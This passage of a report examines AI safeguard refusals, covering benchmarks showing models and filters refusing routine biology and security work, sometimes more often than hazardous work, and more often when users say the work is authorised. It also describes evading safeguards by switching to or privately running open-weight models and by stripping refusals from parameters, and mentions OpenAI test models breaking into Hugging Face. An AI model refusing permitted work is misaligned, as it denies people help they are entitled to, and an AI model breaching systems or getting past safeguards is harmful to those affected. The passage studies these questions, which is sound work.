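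Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had started to reason. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

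Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to alarming vocabulary. The comparison puts the filters at a disadvantage, though, because the team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks were full of them. Several team members also work for biotechnology companies that would benefit from fewer refusals, and the tests predate Fable 5.

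*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording by requesting the same protein-design work on three targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a microbe or toxin under stricter controls. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Models that refused more were not necessarily better at distinguishing between the targets. Grok 4.20 best separated the ordinary targets from the most dangerous ones but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated these two groups much less well than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the most dangerous one.

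However, this benchmark classifies risk by the target named in a request, and a scientist designing a treatment for a toxin has to name the toxin. A model could therefore score perfectly by refusing everyone who works on dangerous diseases, including those trying to cure them.

Better training data can make filters block fewer harmless requests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that, of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, the general-purpose Llama Guard 3 blocked 11.3% and a specialised filter blocked 1.0%. But the specialised filter still couldn't check a user's stated purpose, and its detection rate fell to 92% when users presented dangerous requests as legitimate research.

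### What refusals cost security teams

Defenders have the same difficulty proving their purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a national competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. These rates are probably out of date given the models' age, and they describe the models' own refusals, not those of separate classifiers.

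Models refused more often when told that the work was authorised, rejecting 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. The requests themselves may have differed, but when the team removed the statements from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some suspicion of these statements is justified, since the criminals whose logs Cisco Talos studied also claimed to have permission. Anyone can type such a claim, so it can't reliably distinguish authorised users from criminals. Verified identity is better evidence, but it helps only people who arranged it beforehand.

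Safeguards can also block defenders, which is a serious limitation in an emergency. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This meant submitting real attack commands to an AI model, but the first commercial models they tried had safeguards that blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

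Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco Talos, argues from this case in *The safety penalty* that security teams should not depend on models that may refuse during an attack. When a model refuses, an analyst has to work by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco recommends tracking how often models refuse and keeping an alternative ready. Some practitioners already avoid newer models. SC Media quotes Krell of Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because later safeguards increasingly block legitimate analysis.

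The objection is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much delay refusals cause in a real incident. Bianco writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. In its own account, Hugging Face gives no figure for a delay and says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Models that anyone can download

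A provider runs its classifiers and probes and keeps its account records on its own servers, and users reach the model through those servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any of these safeguards. Nobody else sees the prompts, counts the flags or closes the account, and when the developer retrains a detector, the downloaded copy does not get the update. A company that offers the model to customers can add its own safeguards, but an attacker running the model privately can leave them out.

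The effects of refusal training stay with a downloaded model because they are stored in its parameters. But the user can change those parameters, and people have developed ways to remove refusals. Bianco thinks attackers seldom need to do this, since some open-weight models already have far fewer restrictions.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published a week before Moonshot released K3.1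 Pro.

If these gaps persist, safeguards on a new hosted model mainly delay attackers' access to its abilities by some months. That delay can still be valuable, because six months is long enough for software companies to use the stronger model to find and repair many flaws before attackers can download a comparable one. The delay probably helps less in biology, where developing a vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer than repairing software.

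The gap between open-weight and hosted models is already small enough that refusals send legitimate users elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test with one question about a method for removing human material from patient samples so that the microbes are easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of those answers cost five cents. One question marked by the person who wrote it is weak evidence of which model is better, but the test shows how easily a user can get around a hosted model's refusal.

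Moonshot tried a protection that remains in place after a model is downloaded. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would know less about the subject. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions.

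The rest of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could hardly remove without making the model much less useful. The score also doesn't measure how easily someone could train the missing material back in. Unlike a classifier with a verified-access programme, removal affects every user, so a security team that turned to Kimi K3.1 Pro after a hosted model refused to help would get the same weakened model as an attacker.
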